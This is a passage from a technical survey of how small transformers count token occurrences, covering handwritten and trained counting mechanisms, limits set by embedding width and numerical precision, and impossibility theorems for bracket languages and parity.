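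Other weights for the hidden neuron don't help. If the neuron responds equally to every token, its response to the average is constant. If it responds more strongly to B than to D, its response depends on which other tokens fill the sequence as well as on the current token's count. This symmetry argument is not a formal proof, but it agrees with the training results below. Softmax caused a similar difficulty in the colour-counting task of Ouellette and colleagues, where the weights on matching cells always added up to 1.

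Another token can replace the start token if it occurs a fixed number of times. *Contextual Counting* (2024) reports this in models that count the 1s in separate regions of a sequence. In one model without a start token, the regions' closing delimiters replaced it, and the model failed when the number of regions changed. Other models used the 0s and failed on sequences of different lengths. The histogram task has no such token, because any token can occur any number of times.

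Removing softmax also solves the problem, because the scores no longer have to add up to 1. Each embedding has an extra 1 in every coordinate, so B becomes (1, 2, 1, 1). Identical tokens now score 7 and different tokens score 6. The hidden neuron adds up the coordinates and divides by 5, so each token contributes its score. At a B in A B D D B B, the three Bs contribute 21, the other three tokens contribute 18, and the position's own token adds 1. The total is 40, and subtracting 37 leaves 3, the number of Bs. At a D, the total is 39, which leaves 2.

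The number to subtract, 1 + L(T + 2), depends on the length of the sequence, so a network with these weights works at only one length. The version with a start token and no softmax doesn't have this restriction. In RASP, a programming language that imitates the operations of a transformer, a histogram program with one layer and one head needs a start token. The construction with the extra 1s shows that attention without softmax can count tokens without a start token.

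### Inventory-based counting

The second strategy doesn't need to compare tokens. Attention can be uniform, so at every position the head outputs the share of each token in the sequence. For A B D D B B, the shares of A, B, C and D are (1/6, 1/2, 0, 1/3). The feed-forward layer can then select the share of the token at its position because that token's embedding is added to the head's output.

At a B, the sum is (1/6, 3/2, 0, 1/3). The feed-forward layer has one hidden neuron for each token of the alphabet, which subtracts 1 from that token's coordinate. A share is never above 1, so only the neuron for B stays positive, with a value of 1/2. Multiplying by the length of 6 gives the count of 3. At a D, only the neuron for D is positive, with a value of 1/3, which gives a count of 2.

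This method needs 32 hidden neurons for an alphabet of 32 tokens, while relation-based counting needs one. But it works with softmax and without a start token. It even works with what Behrens and colleagues call linear mixing, which replaces attention with a table of weights that is the same for every input sequence.

Inventory-based counting can also work when attention compares tokens. If identical tokens score 1 and different tokens score 0, softmax raises the share of attention that a B gives to B tokens from 0.50 to 0.73. The neuron for B still receives a value that rises with the count, so the output layer can convert that value to the count. Stronger attention to identical tokens therefore does not prove that a model uses relation-based counting.

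Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, independently describe two similar strategies for counting how often only the last token of a sequence appears. In the first, the model averages the whole sequence and extracts the count from the result. In the second, the last token attends only to tokens identical to itself, and the feed-forward layer recovers the count k from a quantity proportional to 1/k. Their model has positional encodings, so the last position can serve as the token with a known count of one.

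Yehudai and colleagues prove that a feed-forward layer needs a width proportional to the sequence length to invert 1/k accurately when the model must output the count as one number. Relation-based counting needs only one hidden neuron because the models of Behrens and colleagues have a separate output for each possible count, so their output layer grows with the length instead.

### Accuracy of the trained models

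Behrens and colleagues trained these architectures on sequences of 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32. They tried 14 embedding sizes and 14 hidden-layer widths between 1 and 128, with five runs for each combination. Most tokens in a randomly drawn sequence would occur only once, so they generated the sequences to spread the counts more evenly.

The table covers models with at least as many coordinates as tokens in the alphabet.

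| How the model mixes tokens | Hidden neurons in the construction | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with a start token, with or without softmax | 1 | Close to 100% with one neuron |
| Attention without softmax or start token | 1 | Close to 100% with one neuron |
| Attention with softmax, no start token | 32 | Close to 100% only with about 32 neurons or more |
| Linear mixing with softmax | 32 | 100% in an example with 64 neurons |

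Among the attention models, only the one with softmax and no start token needed a wide hidden layer, as the constructions predict. The pattern was similar with alphabets of 15 and 64 tokens, and adding a second layer changed little.

Longer sequences were much harder to learn. With 30 tokens and the same amount of training, accuracy was far below 100% even in settings where a perfect construction exists.

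### What the trained models compute

To find out which strategy the models had learned, Behrens and colleagues examined their attention weights and then tested their feed-forward layers separately.

For relation-based counting, they chose the best of the models with two hidden neurons. It uses a start token, softmax and 45 coordinates per token, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. As in the construction, the start token's attention weight depends on how often the current token occurs. But the trained model attends less to identical tokens than to different ones, while the construction does the opposite.

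The reversed pattern can carry the same information. Suppose the start token and all different tokens score 1 and identical tokens score 0. In a sequence of six tokens, the start token's weight is 0.157 for a count of 1, 0.174 for a count of 2 and 0.196 for a count of 3. The weight rises with the count instead of falling, and a single neuron can read it just as well.

The researchers then gave the feed-forward layer artificial inputs of the form

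$$\alpha\, e_{start} + (1-\alpha)\, e_D + e_B$$

where each e is a learned embedding. The first two terms take the place of the head's output, and the last is the position's own token. Changing α, the share of the start token, changed the predicted count. Replacing B and D with other letters made little difference. The layer therefore responds to the amount of the start token and largely ignores which other tokens are present, as relation-based counting requires.

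They tested two other models for an inventory. The first uses softmax attention without a start token, has 32 hidden neurons and reaches 99.47% accuracy. Its attention is stronger between identical tokens. The second uses linear mixing with softmax, has 64 hidden neurons and reaches 100% accuracy. It gives a position's own token a weight of about 0.16 and each of the others about 0.09, whatever the tokens are.

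The feed-forward layers of these two models behaved alike despite the difference in attention. The researchers mixed the embeddings of B, C and D in varying proportions, then added one of the three embeddings again to represent the position's own token. The predicted count depended mainly on that token's share of the mixture. For example, with a mixture of 50% B, 30% C and 20% D, a layer with an inventory should base its answer on the 50% when the position's own token is B, and on the 20% when it is D.

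Attention maps alone would be a poor guide to which strategy a model uses, because the inventory-based model has stronger attention between identical tokens than the relation-based model does. The experiments with artificial mixtures are better evidence because they change the feed-forward layer's input directly and test the result against what each strategy predicts.

The tests still cover only a few selected models and a few of the 32 letters, so they don't show how often training produces each strategy. The learned weights also differ from the handwritten ones. In some models with linear mixing, for instance, the count seems to be spread over several hidden neurons instead of one per token.

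There is some evidence of counting with a start token outside these small models. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports features in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that use the start token to count occurrences of a token. Some of these features are in the first layer.

### When a model has room for both strategies

A model that can count with one hidden neuron may have 32 or more, which is enough for an inventory. Behrens and colleagues could not determine which strategy such models use. The best accuracy of attention without softmax or a start token fell from 100% to 99% with the extra neurons.

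They looked for evidence of each method in the singular values of the first feed-forward matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix responds along each of its main directions. Relation-based counting needs only one direction, so one singular value should be much larger than the rest. An inventory needs a direction for each of the 32 tokens, so 32 values should be large.

Models that can only use an inventory did have 32 large values followed by a drop. In models that can use either strategy, the largest value was often clearly larger than the others, but the values still dropped slightly after the 32nd. This could mean that these models combine both strategies.

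The small drop near the 32nd value may also have a simpler cause. The layer's inputs are combinations of about 32 embeddings, so training mostly changes the matrix along the directions those embeddings span. This could produce the drop even if the model never uses an inventory. Removing the strongest direction from the matrix would be a more direct test, because a model with a working inventory should still count without that direction.

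### Two stable solutions with positional encodings

The same architecture can also learn different solutions. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) found that a one-layer transformer with positional encodings can solve the histogram task using either positional attention, which depends on where tokens are, or semantic attention, which depends on what they are.

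They reserved half of each embedding's coordinates for the token and half for its position, then restricted attention to one half or the other by fixing some query and key weights at zero. After training on 35,000 sequences of 15 tokens, both versions were about 99.9% accurate. In the positional solution, attention hardly depended on the tokens, and the feed-forward layer did the counting. In the semantic solution, identical tokens attended more to each other.

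Cui and colleagues then let the fixed weights change, added a little noise and continued training. The weights moved a distance of only about 0.6 in the positional model and 0.5 in the semantic one, compared with about 160 during the original training. Both solutions are therefore stable, so a model that reaches one is unlikely to switch to the other.

The semantic solution in Cui and colleagues' model is not necessarily relation-based counting. The model uses softmax and has no start token. In Behrens and colleagues' experiments, such a model attended more to identical tokens but counted with an inventory. Positional encodings and layer normalization might also make other methods possible in Cui and colleagues' model.

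### How the amount of data can favour one solution

The counting experiment used only one amount of training data. To study the effect of more data, Cui and colleagues analysed a simpler task that involves no counting. Each input consists of two random vectors with d coordinates, and the model has to learn how a target attention layer mixes them. The target attention matrix is

$$(1-\omega)\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{d}\,x\,q_\star q_\star^\top x^\top\right) + \omega A$$

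where the rows of x are the two vectors. The first term is semantic, because it depends on how far each vector points along a hidden direction $q_\star$. The second is positional, because A is a fixed matrix. The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

The model learns a single vector q, which it uses for both queries and keys. During training, q can align with either the positional encodings or the hidden direction $q_\star$, and each alignment corresponds to a separate minimum of the training loss.

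Which minimum is lower depends on α, the number of training examples divided by d. For a wide range of ω, the positional solution has the lower training loss when α is below a threshold, and the semantic solution does when α is above it. The threshold rises with ω because a weaker semantic part takes more data to detect.

The switch is perfectly sharp only as d and the number of examples both grow to infinity. The derivation relies on a convergence assumption that Cui and colleagues do not prove, but experiments with d = 1,000 agreed well with the predictions.

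The threshold determines which solution fits the training data best, but training may not reach that solution. Cui and colleagues usually started training close to the solution they wanted to study. When they started from random weights, training sometimes reached the positional solution, sometimes the semantic one and sometimes neither.

Even unlimited data may not lead a model to the better solution. Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, analysed training on a nearly identical task in which the model sees each example only once. At ω = 0.67, the semantic solution has the lowest loss, but steepest descent from a random start leads to the positional one. Their theory predicts that training switches from the semantic to the positional solution as ω rises past about 0.64, and simulations with d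 = 1,000 showed a gradual change around that value.

The amount of training data can also affect what attention heads learn. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERT models, which predict missing words, on datasets of different sizes. Heads that follow grammatical relations between words emerged sharply over a particular range of dataset sizes, and prediction error changed abruptly as they did. In a simpler model that could be analysed mathematically, heads trained on too little data sometimes differed only because they had fitted chance patterns in the training set.

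None of these studies varied the amount of data in a counting task. Behrens and colleagues generated new sequences throughout training, five million for each model, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain which counting strategy their models learned.

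## How width and numerical precision limit counting

The counting networks in the previous section need at least as many coordinates as the alphabet has tokens, but language models have far fewer. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) lists about 128,000 tokens and 8,192 coordinates for Llama 3 70B, and about 262,000 tokens and 5,376 coordinates for Gemma 3 27B. A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular vectors, so most token vectors in these models must overlap with others. A count of one token then includes contributions from tokens whose vectors overlap with its own.

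### How overlapping vectors distort a count

Suppose three tokens share two dimensions, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). A network can read the number of As by adding up the token vectors and taking the dot product of the sum with A. Each A contributes 1 and each B contributes 0, but each C contributes 0.6.

| Sequence | True count of A | Reading for A |
|---|---|---|
| A B B B | 1 | 1 |
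| A B B C | 1 | 1.6 |
| A A B B | 2 | 2 |
| A C C C | 1 | 2.8 |

The first three readings are still in the right order, so a threshold between 1.6 and 2 would separate one A from two. The last sequence has only one A but the highest reading, so no threshold works for all four.

The unequal overlaps cause the problem. If the three vectors were 120° apart, every pair would have a dot product of −0.5. In a sequence of four tokens, the readings for one, two, three and four As would then be −0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4, whatever the other tokens were. But T vectors with equal overlaps need at least T − 1 dimensions, so this arrangement saves only one dimension.

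Input embeddings in real language models overlap unevenly. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) measured the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) between all pairs of input embeddings in 13 models. In the smallest GPT-2, the average was 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A network with access to the sequence length could correct for the average, but not for the variation around it.

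### How much overlap a whole-number answer tolerates

Counts are whole numbers, so a reading can be slightly wrong and still give the right answer. The mutual coherence M of a set of vectors is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of them. In a sequence of 10 tokens, a token that occurs once has nine others around it, so its reading is at most 1 + 9M. A token that occurs twice has eight others, so its reading is at least 2 − 8M. The two ranges stay apart if 17M is less than 1. Larger counts leave fewer other tokens to interfere, so for length L the condition is

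$$M < \frac{1}{2L-3}$$

The Welch bound limits how small the coherence can be when T vectors share d dimensions, with d no larger than T:

$$M \ge \sqrt{\frac{T-d}{d\,(T-1)}}$$

For three vectors in two dimensions, the bound is 0.5, and vectors spaced 120° apart achieve it. Combining the two formulas gives a minimum dimension for this kind of guarantee. For 32 token types and sequences of 10 tokens, Behrens and colleagues derive dimensions of 29, 30 and 7 in *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), a version of their counting paper. The following calculation reproduces the first two and corrects the third.

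| How the network counts | Vectors | Coherence must be below | Minimum dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory with linear mixing | 32 | 1/17 | 28.9, so 29 |
| Comparing tokens, with a start token and no softmax | 33 | 1/17 | 29.7, so 30 |
| Inventory with attention and no softmax | 32 | 1/3 | 7.2, so 8 |

The start token is the 33rd vector in the second row. In the third row, each overlap applies twice, first in the attention score and again when the feed-forward layer reads the result, so an overlap of 0.3 contributes only 0.3² = 0.09. Squares are never negative, so nine interfering tokens cause no confusion if 9M² is below 1. The dimension of 7 comes from this case, but 7.2 has to be rounded up to 8.

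These are the smallest dimensions that the Welch bound permits. For many combinations of T and d, no set of vectors reaches the bound, so a working network may need more coordinates. The savings also shrink as sequences get longer. At length 20, the formula for linear mixing requires all 32 coordinates, and the formula for attention without softmax requires 13.

### How sharp attention suppresses overlaps

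Softmax can reduce the interference much further because it turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. Suppose the last token of C C C A attends to the whole sequence, and each score is β times the dot product. The A gets a score of β and each C gets 0.6β, so each C has $e^{-0.4\beta}$ times the weight of the A.

To recover the count, the network can mark the last position with a 1 in a separate coordinate, as in the construction of Yehudai and colleagues. The head's output in that coordinate is the attention weight on the last position, which should be close to 1 divided by the count. With β = 1, this weight is 0.33 for C C C A and 0.37 for B B A A, so C C C A appears to have more As than B B A A, though it has one and B B A A has two. With β = 10, the weights are 0.95 and 0.50, close to the correct values of 1 and 1/2.

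Yehudai and colleagues calculate how sharp the attention has to be. For vectors of length 1, the total interference stays below half a token if

$$\beta \ge \frac{\ln(2L)}{1-J}$$

Here J is the largest cosine similarity between any two different tokens. Unlike the coherence M, it takes the sign into account. Two opposite vectors have a similarity of −1, which would raise M to 1 but is harmless here, because a negative score only lowers a token's weight. J can be high as long as it is clearly below 1, so the token vectors can be very compact. For example, each token can have a different binary code, with its digits written as +1 and −1. Any two codes of b digits differ in at least one digit, so their cosine similarity is at most 1 − 2/b. Six digits are enough for 32 tokens and a start token. J is then at most 2/3, and β = 9 is sharp enough for sequences of 10 tokens.

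The softmax construction of Behrens and colleagues needs ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ + 2 coordinates, which is 8 for 32 tokens, although they again give 7. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) use the same method for retrieval in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*. They give each of N positions one of N nearly perpendicular vectors, which takes a number of dimensions proportional to log N. A single sharp attention layer can then retrieve the token at any requested position.

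These compact vectors require higher precision because the network has to distinguish 1/k from 1/(k + 1), and the gap between them shrinks roughly as 1/k². For counts of 9 and 10, the values are 0.111 and 0.100. For counts of 203 and 204, they are so close that bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in large models, rounds both to the same number. The required sharpness, β, also grows with the sequence length and the number of digits in the codes. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens needs only 17 binary digits, but for sequences of 1,000 tokens β would have to be about 65.

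### Counting one token when the vocabulary is large

In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Yehudai and colleagues study how vocabulary size, dimension and sequence length together limit counting. In their first task, Query Count, the model must output how many times the last token of a sequence occurs in it. For the sequence a a b b a c c d a, the answer is 4.

The averaging strategy from the previous section solves this task at any length if the network has at least as many coordinates as tokens. When the vocabulary is at least twice the dimension, the Welch bound guarantees that two of the token vectors have an overlap of at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$. If half the sequence consists of one of these tokens and half of the other, a count read from the sum is wrong by at least

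$$\frac{L}{2\sqrt{2d-1}}$$

With 64 coordinates and 200 tokens, the error on a true count of 100 is almost 9. This limit applies only to counting by summation. Sharp attention avoids it, but requires the wide feed-forward layer described in the previous section.

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to networks of any depth. If a ball of radius R in d dimensions contains T token vectors, two of them must be within $2R/(T^{1/d}-1)$ of each other. Call these tokens u and v, and compare a sequence of N copies of u followed by another u with N copies of v followed by u. The correct answers differ by N, but the inputs are almost the same. If K limits how much the network can magnify a difference between inputs, its error on at least one of the two sequences is at least

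$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{K R}{T^{1/d}-1}$$

An accurate network therefore needs a large K, which means large weights. The term $T^{1/d}$ increases with the vocabulary and approaches 1 as the dimension grows. Yehudai and colleagues misstate this when they explain the formula, saying that the term approaches 1 as the vocabulary grows.

Any two vectors in the ball are within 2R of each other, so the vocabulary adds nothing to the bound until T exceeds $2^d$. With 16 coordinates, that means more than 65,536 tokens. This threshold agrees with the constructions that need only about log₂ T coordinates, but it is far above T = d, where summation starts to fail, so the theorem doesn't explain that failure. The proof also leaves out positional encodings, although the sharp-attention method uses one to mark the last position.

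### Finding the most frequent token in one layer

The second task, Most Frequent Element, asks for the highest count of any token in the sequence. For this task, Yehudai and colleagues prove a limit on one-layer transformers that holds however large the weights are. With h heads, d coordinates and p bits per number, the model can be correct on every sequence only if

$$d\,h\,p \ge c\,\min(T, L)$$

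for some constant c. The size of the feed-forward layer makes no difference.

The proof uses a problem from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something together. Alice and Bob each have a subset of the numbers 1 to n and want to know whether the subsets overlap. In the worst case they have to exchange about n bits.

They could use a transformer to find out. Alice writes the first half of a sequence and Bob writes the second half. For each number in her set, Alice writes a token that she and Bob both use for that number. For each number missing from her set, she writes a filler token that occurs nowhere else. Bob does the same with his set and different filler tokens. If Alice has {1, 3} and Bob has {2, 3}, the token for 3 appears twice, so the highest count is 2. If their sets had no number in common, every token would appear once and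 the highest count would be 1.

Each attention head computes a weighted average over both halves. Alice can add up her part of the average and send it to Bob as about d numbers of p bits for each head. Bob adds his part and runs the feed-forward layer. If dhp were much smaller than n, they could solve the problem with fewer bits than it requires, which is impossible.

The argument works only for one layer. With two layers, the first can pass information between positions before the second computes its average, so Alice can no longer summarize her half in a few numbers. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues show that to decide whether two sets overlap, a one-layer transformer's size must grow in proportion to the input length, but a two-layer transformer's size only has to grow with the logarithm of that length. Yehudai and colleagues therefore use the distance between token vectors to derive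 their limits for deeper networks. These limits again restrict the size of the weights and do not rule out a solution.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) gives further evidence that transformers have no general inability to count. Its main theorem is that they can test any combination of polynomial inequalities between token counts, such as whether the number of As times the number of Bs exceeds the number of Cs. Some transformers can do this without positional encodings or a mask. Yehudai and colleagues point out that most earlier theory of this kind assumes a small, fixed vocabulary. Such a theorem is compatible with the limits they describe, which concern how a network must grow as the vocabulary or the sequence grows.

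### What training found

The near-perfect models of Behrens and colleagues in the previous section had at least as many coordinates as tokens, while the logarithmic dimensions come from handwritten constructions.

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 coordinates on Query Count, using sequences of 50 to 200 tokens and vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. They measured normalized error, the average absolute error divided by the expected count, so being off by 1 produces a larger error when the expected count is 2 than when it is 20. For comparison, they calculated the error of always guessing the average count.

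The models easily beat this guess with small vocabularies. Their error rose steadily with vocabulary size and matched that of the guess once the vocabulary was well above the dimension. Models with 64 coordinates got worse more slowly than smaller ones. Adding layers and heads also delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Yehudai and colleagues describe a sharp transition where the vocabulary size equals the dimension, but the gradual rise in error is weaker evidence for a threshold at exactly that point than a sudden jump would be.

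Crowded vectors are one possible cause of the decline, and less training on each token is another. Every model trained on about 1.5 million sequences, so each token was the one to count about 96,000 times with a vocabulary of 16, but only about 3,000 times with a vocabulary of 512. Increasing training in proportion to vocabulary size would separate the two explanations. The failures also do not show that these dimensions are too small for any solution. Binary codes for 512 tokens need only nine digits, so even 16 coordinates leave room for the sharp-attention method if the feed-forward layer is wide enough.

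The gap between construction and training was larger on Most Frequent Element. Yehudai and colleagues prove that one layer is enough when the dimension equals the vocabulary size, with a feed-forward width that grows as the square of the vocabulary size. But their trained models, with three layers and three heads, barely beat the simple guess on a vocabulary of 16. All of these models had at least 16 coordinates, so overlapping vectors can't be the reason.

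The models also generalized poorly to longer sequences. Their error rose steeply on sequences of up to 400 tokens after training on sequences of 50, with a vocabulary of 32. They struggled with tokens that never occurred in training because the vectors for those tokens stayed at their random starting values. When all tokens had fixed random vectors instead of learned ones, the models could count tokens they had never seen. This suggests that they had learned to use the relations between vectors instead of memorizing a detector for each token.

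### Causal masks and positional encodings

Width and precision also affect how a model identifies which tokens to count. In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues had transformers count the 1s in each of four regions marked by square brackets in sequences of 512 symbols. Each model had one encoder layer to process the sequence and one decoder layer to produce the four counts.

A causal mask makes the regions easy to identify. Each 1 can attend equally to all the brackets before it and compute the share that are opening brackets. This share is 1/2 between regions, and 1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/7 inside the first, second, third and fourth regions. The decoder can attend only to 1s with the right share. The share inside each later region is closer to 1/2, so a model that handles many regions needs higher precision.

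The best trained model, which had a causal mask, a start token and no positional encoding, used this method. Models without a causal mask performed very poorly, even though the task does not require reading from left to right. Without positional encodings, such models cannot tell which symbols lie inside a region. Golkar and colleagues prove that reproducing a causal mask exactly with absolute positional encodings takes at least as many dimensions as the sequence has symbols, which would be 512 here. An approximate mask can need far fewer, and Redwood's bracket classifier learned one from its positional encodings. The theorem may help explain why training was difficult, but it does not show that these models were incapable of solving the task.

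Among the causal models, those without positional encodings reached the highest accuracy, but training often failed to find a good solution. Training found good solutions more reliably with rotary encodings. The best rotary model relied mainly on the coordinates that rotate most slowly, so it largely ignored position and used the same method as the best model without encodings. Models with absolute encodings did considerably worse. The best of them gave extra attention to particular positions, although no position has a special role in the task. ALiBi reduces attention to distant symbols. Models using it did better when this reduction was weaker, and no better than chance when it was strong.

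The best model's decoder attended to the start token and the 1s in the relevant region, and the balance of attention between them determined a probability for each possible count. As counts increased, even this model became less certain and spread its probability over a wider range of neighbouring numbers.

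## What theory rules out for brackets and counting

Many of the limits in the previous section apply only to a particular kind of network, such as a one-layer transformer or one with small weights. Similarly, an impossibility theorem about brackets rules out a proposed mechanism only if the model meets the theorem's assumptions about attention, layers, numerical precision and input length. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved the best-known of these theorems, which concern bracket languages and parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s.

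### Making a hard-attention model ignore its input

Under hard attention, each head reads only the position with the highest score, and Hahn assumes that ties go to the first of the tied positions. In the first layer, a score depends only on two symbols and their positions. Suppose a head at the last position gives its highest possible score to a 1 at position 5. If position 5 contains a 1, the head reads that position whatever the other symbols are.

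Hahn extends this to all heads at once. Fixing a small share of the symbols in the right way restricts every first-layer head to a bounded number of positions. Each first-layer vector then depends on only a few symbols, and the same argument applies to the next layer. After the last layer, the output depends on at most c of the symbols still free, where c depends on the network but not on the string's length.

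In a long enough string, some free symbols therefore have no effect on the output. Flipping any one of them changes the parity, so the network must get some strings wrong. For Dyck-1, Hahn sets the first fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing brackets. In a string of 1,000 brackets, the argument fixes at most 100 more and leaves at least 500 free. The free brackets determine whether the string balances, but the output depends on only c of them. The same argument rules out Dyck-2.

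The theorem doesn't apply to the averaging construction for Dyck-1, where a head attends equally to every position. Some theorists use a version of hard attention that averages all the positions tied for the highest score, and that version can carry out the construction. So whether "hard attention" can recognize Dyck-1 depends on how the model treats ties.

### How softmax dilutes a single symbol

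If all scores lie between −A and A, softmax cannot give any position in a string of length n a weight above

$$\frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

With A = 2, this limit is 5.5% at length 1,001 and 0.55% at length 10,001. Changing one earlier symbol therefore affects the last position by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The feed-forward layers can magnify the effect, but only by a factor that doesn't grow with the string's length.

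If two long prefixes differ only in the type of one open bracket, so that one needs `)` next and the other needs `]`, the network gives nearly the same probabilities for both. Hahn concludes that the network's cross-entropy (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct symbol) stays a fixed amount above the optimum on Dyck-2 and approaches chance level on parity.

This limit also applies when a head attends to the top of the stack. Sharma and colleagues found heads that put about 98% of their attention weight there. If all other positions score equally, putting 98% of the weight on one of 100 positions requires a score about 8.5 higher than the rest. Among 10,000 positions, the same difference in score gives a weight of only 33%. A head with fixed parameters can therefore attend mostly to the right bracket at the lengths tested in an experiment but give it much less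 weight in much longer strings.

### Why accurate models do not contradict these theorems

Hahn's theorem limiting accuracy applies to hard attention, but trained models use softmax attention. For softmax, Hahn proves a limit only on confidence, and a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.501 still counts as correct. Hahn explains that proving an equally strong limit on the accuracy of softmax models would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

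Both theorems also concern sufficiently long strings. Hahn notes that for any fixed maximum length, some transformer makes no errors on strings up to that length. The longest bracket strings Yao and colleagues tested had 3,240 tokens.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that computes parity, whether the number of 1s is odd or even, for strings of any length. It shows how far accuracy and confidence can diverge. Let k be the number of 1s and n the length of the string, including a start token at position 0. The first layer averages the symbols to get k/n, compares this with each position's encoding i/n, and marks the position where i = k. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another attends more to even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position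 is odd or even. For `10110`, the mark is at position 3, so the number of 1s is odd.

For even n, the final score is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. The sign is always right. But with c = 1 and n = 100, the score is only 0.00015 away from zero, so the right answer gets a probability of about 0.50004. In tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the network was always correct, while its cross-entropy approached 1 bit per string, the same as for random guessing.

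### Ways around the limits

Layer normalization can restore the lost confidence. Without the small constant that prevents division by zero, it magnifies any nonzero score to the same size. Hahn's softmax proof doesn't apply then, because it assumes a fixed limit on magnification. With a typical constant of 0.00001, however, a score of 0.00015 becomes only about 0.05, and confidence still fades as strings get longer. Hahn's proof also doesn't cover the unlimited-depth version of Yao and colleagues' two-layer network, because its normalization can magnify differences by a factor proportional to the string length n.

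Another remedy is to multiply the attention scores by log n, where n is the length of the string. Chiang and Cholak tested this on the task of deciding whether a string starts with a 1. Ordinary transformers trained on strings of 10 symbols did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000. If the first position scores 1 and all others 0 before scaling, the scaling gives the first position a weight of n/(2n − 1), which is always above one half. Models trained with the scaling reached perfect accuracy on the long strings. The scaling also improved machine translation of sentences longer than those in training, raising BLEU, a standard quality score, from 11.4 to 12.4.

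Multiplying attention scores by log n can be too little for brackets. Yao and colleagues' pair-removal classifier may have to choose between two unmatched brackets whose scores differ by only 1/n. To replace the classifier's hard attention with softmax, Yao and colleagues multiply the scores by a factor that grows at least as fast as n log(nD).

Hahn's hard-attention argument does not apply to bounded Dyck languages of small depth, because it starts with hundreds of opening brackets in a row, which no string in such a language contains. A few symbols can also be enough to rule a string out, since three opening brackets in a row exceed a depth of 2. This is why the pair-removal classifier can recognize bounded Dyck languages with hard attention.

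### How much precision depth two requires

The precision that hard attention needs grows with log n even for Dyck-(k, 2), as Yao and colleagues proved.

The proof counts the vectors that a network can represent. With k bracket types and p bits for a position, there are (2k + 2) × 2ᵖ possible input vectors, which is 48 for k = 2 and p = 3. If a layer has three heads, one without a mask, one with past positions masked and one with future positions masked, its output can take at most 48⁴ values (about 5.3 million), however long the string is.

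The proof can therefore fix about 1% of the positions in a long enough string so that every head reads only those positions. It fixes only complete pairs such as `()` and nested blocks such as `[()]`, so the depth never has to exceed 2. The network then cannot detect an error among the remaining brackets.

Neither of the two hard-attention theorems implies the other. Hahn's theorem allows unlimited precision but needs depth that grows with the string, while the theorem by Yao and colleagues needs only depth 2 but limits precision. In practice the precision requirement is mild, since 20 bits can number a million positions.

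The precision theorem also depends on how the model breaks ties. Its proof ranks all possible vectors in a fixed order, so position is never used to choose between two different vectors. If ties went to the nearest position, the pair-removal classifier could drop the position term from its scores and still find the nearest unmatched bracket, so it would need only a fixed number of bits at any length.

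### Parity needs at least two layers

A machine with two states can compute parity by switching state at every 1. In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs on 27 formal languages. The LSTMs did well on the regular languages, but the transformers had trouble with those that involve periodic patterns or counting modulo a number, including parity. Chiang and Cholak also failed to train a transformer on parity, although they had already constructed one that computes it.

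*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity, even with softmax and unlimited precision. The proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of positions in a random string where flipping the symbol changes the answer. For parity, this equals the string length n. For majority, which asks whether more than half of the symbols are 1s, it grows only as √n. At length 100, the values are 100 for parity and about 8 for majority.

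In a single layer, each head's output is a ratio of two weighted sums of the input symbols. The final answer then depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of limited degree, whatever the feed-forward layer does. A known theorem implies that the average sensitivity of such a function grows little faster than √n, so the function cannot be parity. One layer can compute majority, which takes only an average and a threshold, much like testing whether the nesting depth is above zero. One layer also cannot recognize Reset-Dyck-1, but for a different reason than parity.

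Kozachinskiy and colleagues also constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity with or without a causal mask. It uses softmax, no layer normalization, and positional encodings that don't depend on the length of the string. Like Chiang and Cholak's network, it finds the position whose number equals a count of 1s and reads whether that position is even or odd. It avoids the softmax limit because its encodings, and hence its scores, grow without bound. Some coordinates grow as the tenth power of the position, which is 10³⁰ at position 1,000, so training seems unlikely to find this solution.

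The table compares the assumptions of the four theorems.

| Theorem | Attention | Layers | Precision | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn, hard attention | Hard | Any fixed number | Unlimited | Parity and Dyck-1 at every length |
| Hahn, softmax | Softmax with limited magnification | Any fixed number | Unlimited | High confidence on long strings |
| Yao and colleagues | Hard, ties not settled by position | Any fixed number | Grows more slowly than log n | Dyck-(k, 2) at every length |
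| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | Softmax | One | Unlimited | Parity at every length |

### Why parity is hard to learn

Chiang and Cholak varied only the weight in their network that computes k/n, whose correct value is 1. If the weight is 1.01, the network marks position 101 instead of 100 for a string with 100 ones, which flips the answer. As the weight changes, the loss rises and falls so rapidly that gradient descent would be unlikely to find the correct value.

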